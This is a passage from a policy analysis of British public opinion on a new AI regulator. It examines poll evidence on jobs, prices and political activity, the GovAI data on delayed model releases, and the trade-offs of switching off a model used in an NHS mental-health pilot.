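Diffusion replies that AI already affects the things voters worry about. This argument is most convincing on jobs. According to ONS (2026), the share of people selecting employment rose from 31% in June 2024 to 54% in June 2026, and nearly half of adults under 50 thought AI could put their own job at risk. In Lancaster University's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising*, an analyst at its Work Foundation says AI "appears to be compounding" these fears, but also mentions redundancies and a slowing labour market, which could explain much of the rise without AI.

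The focus groups were angry about prices. Before the moderator had finished reading out a scenario in which insurers used AI to adjust prices, everyone in one group believed it was already happening. Sarah, from Darlington, felt "kind of ripped off". Diffusion suggests telling voters that "AI is why your insurance premium went up".

Campaigners might win attention by linking AI to insurance premiums, but this is a weak argument for a new AI regulator. The Financial Conduct Authority already regulates insurers, and in 2022 it stopped them from charging renewing home and motor customers more than new ones. The rule applies whether or not an algorithm sets the price. Someone angry about their premium could reasonably want more rules like this without caring whether AISI can test a new Google model. As campaigners tie AI more closely to everyday concerns, the obvious remedy more often falls to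 an existing regulator.

### Whether active supporters would act on AI

Diffusion also argues that supporters of regulation are more politically active than opponents. In the past year, 57% of Alarmed Populists and 53% of Pragmatic Sceptics had signed a petition, and roughly a quarter had contacted their MP, while 45% of Market Optimists had taken no political action. Diffusion concludes that people who want strong regulation "will punish you if you do not deliver", while those who prefer a lighter touch "mostly will not show up".

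The figures measure different things. If 45% of Market Optimists did nothing, 55% did something, which is close to the 57% of Alarmed Populists who signed a petition. The share of Alarmed Populists who did anything is probably higher than 57%, so there may well be a real gap, but these figures don't show how big it is.

The mindsets also don't separate supporters from opponents well, since 69% of Market Optimists chose strong laws. Alarmed Populists and Pragmatic Sceptics make up only about 40% of the people who chose strong laws, calculated by multiplying each mindset's share of the public by its support for them. Nearly a quarter of those people are Market Optimists or in the Uncertain Middle, and 53% of the Uncertain Middle had done nothing.

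The bigger problem is that the activity could have been about any issue. A person who signed a petition to save a local library counts as active, and signing takes about a minute. To find out whether supporters would act on AI, a pollster would have to ask whether they had ever contacted an MP about it, or whether they would refuse to vote for a party that dropped the regulator. General activity shows only that campaigners could mobilise some of these people fairly easily.

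There is some evidence that people act on their concerns about AI in their private lives. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 42% deliberately limit how much they use it, largely because of worries such as privacy. These people have accepted a small inconvenience, which goes further than agreeing with a pollster, but their choice has no political consequences for ministers.

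### Safety against speed, money and competition

Unlike most polls, the Ada Lovelace Institute's September 2025 poll of 1,928 adults included a trade-off in several of its statements. The table uses the wording Parker published.

| What the statement proposed | Cost it named | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not rolling out AI products and services until they are proved safe | "even if this slows things down" | 89% agreed |
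| Restricting or banning some uses on ethical or social grounds | "even if they bring economic benefit" | Almost three-quarters agreed |
| Prioritising support for UK AI companies | "even if that means not using more powerful AI products" from abroad | Less than a quarter disagreed |
| Keeping up with other countries on AI | "even if this means lighter rules" | 38% agreed |

Support for caution clearly survived the mention of a cost. It was about 15 points lower when the cost was losing an economic benefit than when it was a delay, but the proposals also differed, so the costs may not explain the whole gap. The statement about bans was also easy to accept because it covered only "some uses". Someone who wanted to ban only sexual deepfakes could agree with it without expecting much harm to the economy.

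None of these statements involves a direct trade-off between fairness and money, although a ban on ethical or social grounds comes close. TechRound reports that 91% believed AI systems must treat people fairly, but they could agree without giving anything up. An employer would face the trade-off if it had to abandon cheap recruitment software because it was unfair.

The third statement is the most relevant to a regulator that might cause Britain to lose access to foreign models, but Parker gives the least information about it, reporting only that less than a quarter disagreed. The rest could include many people who had no view. Respondents were also considering a loss of access that came from helping British companies, which some might value more than safety testing. The last row is also incomplete, since it shows that 38% accepted lighter rules to keep up with other countries but not how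 many rejected the idea.

Greenberg's *70% of UK Public Concerned About the Economic Impact of AI* quotes Elena Simperl, who directs King's College London's AI institute, as saying that the public "isn't asking us to slow down on AI" and wants it done better. Her view is compatible with the 89% if people would accept delay but don't actively want it. But 65% of Diffusion's respondents said AI was developing too fast and only 2% said too slowly, so many people may want it to slow down for its own sake.

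Economic arguments against regulation may be weak partly because many people don't expect AI to help the economy. The Tony Blair Institute and Ipsos surveyed 3,727 UK adults between 30 May and 4 June 2025, and 39% saw AI mainly as a risk to the economy while 20% saw it as an opportunity. People who see AI mainly as a risk would not think they were giving up much by accepting slower growth in AI. The other 41% chose neither, and their support for regulation might depend much more on which benefit would be lost.

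People who don't use AI also have less to lose directly. Margetts and Mökander report that in the same survey, 56% of people who had never used AI saw it as a risk to society, compared with 26% of weekly users. Disengaged Traditionalists, most of whom had never used an AI tool, overwhelmingly chose strong laws. In June 2026, the ONS found that 63% of adults aged 16 to 29 had used AI for work or education in the past year, compared with 3% of those aged 70 and over. Losing a chatbot would therefore hardly affect many of the firmest supporters of strong laws, although losing a system at their hospital might.

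A growing number of people would notice if a regulator switched off an AI system. In mid-2025, 23% of workers used generative AI at work at least once a week. By October 2026, half of Britons used AI every week, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*. Even if the majority support in 2025 was sincere, it could shrink as more people come to depend on products a regulator might withdraw.

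### The cost of late or missing models

Opponents of strict powers warn that foreign companies would release models late in Britain, or not at all. Smith writes that "regulatory friction" is already causing delays, citing a figure that 7% of model releases were delayed or withheld. That figure comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. The study covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 7% of these releases in the UK and 11% in the EU.

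GovAI counted 68 cases and tentatively named regulation as the main cause of 56. The 68 cases evidently cover both Britain and the EU, since 7% of the 375 releases is about 26 and 11% is about 41. If regulation was the main cause of the same proportion of cases in each market, it held up about 22 releases in Britain, or 6% of the total. The true British figure is probably a little lower, because GovAI found greater regulatory barriers in the EU.

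The regulation was mainly data protection law, especially its limits on training models with personal data. Releases that handled images, audio or live video seemed to face more difficulty than text releases. Nobody had to wait for a safety test, so the 7% figure is a poor guide to how much delay a testing power would cause. GovAI also found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed releases. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the study, and the EU could not enforce them until August 2026, so this is weak evidence that laws written specifically for AI don't cause delays.

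Smith's claim that this was "already" happening was out of date by 2026. In the first five months of that year, the companies did not delay or withhold any public release in Britain or the EU. Over the whole eight years, Britain never waited for the model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which compares models' overall ability, but the EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it ranked first.

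American policy may now be a bigger obstacle than European regulation. GovAI notes that US export controls led Anthropic to pull two models, Fable and the restricted version of Mythos. AISI also lost 17 days of access because of a White House request in September. Neither interruption depended on British law, so keeping rules light would not have prevented them.

A new regulator could still add delays if it required companies to submit every model for testing before release. A company might also decide that Britain was too small a market to justify the testing. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, told Euronews (2026) that policymakers should be "calibrated to the risk" of delaying their citizens' access.

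Smith's best argument is that delay can itself be dangerous. In October 2026, somebody used OpenAI's tools to discover a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate 70% of websites use. If British security teams got such tools three months after attackers abroad, a safety rule could leave the country more exposed to attack. The Ada Lovelace Institute used statements that set safety against speed, money and competition, but none that set one kind of safety against another.

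### If a hospital lost its model

Health care would probably be the hardest test of support for a switch-off power. It was the only subject on which Diffusion's focus groups wanted more AI, provided it filled gaps in public services and the commercial terms served the public. Rory, the NHS clinician who said this power was missing, was running a pilot in children's mental health. If it works, a teenager with suicidal thoughts will wait 12 weeks for a first appointment instead of 18.

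Suppose the pilot succeeds, it depends on an American company's model, and ten teenagers join the waiting list each week. The regulator discovers that the model sometimes marks urgent cases as routine, and orders the company to withdraw it for eight weeks. Eighty teenagers may then wait up to six weeks longer. The order spares about eight of them a dangerous mistake if the model misclassified one case in ten, but only about one if it misclassified one in a hundred, and overstretched staff might make as many mistakes themselves.

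The decision is more uncomfortable if the danger has nothing to do with the clinic. AISI might find that the model sorts referrals well but also helps criminals break into banks. Switching it off would protect other people but make the teenagers wait longer. Many supporters of the power might accept that, but the phrase "switch off unsafe systems" does not make clear that a system can be safe for patients and still endanger others.

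A regulator could give hospitals notice before switching off a model, or order the company to block only the dangerous use, but it would first need to know who relied on the model. Helen, a GP partner in Bristol, described a trainee who had run a patient's blood results through ChatGPT without asking anyone, and no register would list the trainee's surgery as a user.

Respondents might have more mixed views of a switch-off order that affected their own employer. A call centre worker who lost an AI assistant would have slower, duller days, and the firm might lose business. But the worker might also be relieved if the assistant had seemed likely to replace them. In June 2026, the ONS found that 25% of adults thought AI could make their job easier, while nearly half of those under 50 thought it could put their job at risk. Some people presumably gave both answers.

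No British poll or deliberative exercise appears to have asked people whether they would still support the regulator if its orders caused problems such as longer hospital waiting lists. In the closest poll result, Diffusion's respondents split almost evenly over sharing anonymised NHS data, where protecting the data could mean giving up new treatments. That split is a reason to doubt that 78% would back an order that lengthened a waiting list.

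A deliberative exercise would suit the question better than a poll, because participants could hear from experts and debate the details before deciding. Organisers could describe two shutdown orders, one for the model in a clinic like Rory's and one for a piece of hiring software. Support might fall sharply for the clinic order, because a longer wait can harm a patient, but hold up well for the hiring order, because an employer can go back to reading applications by hand.
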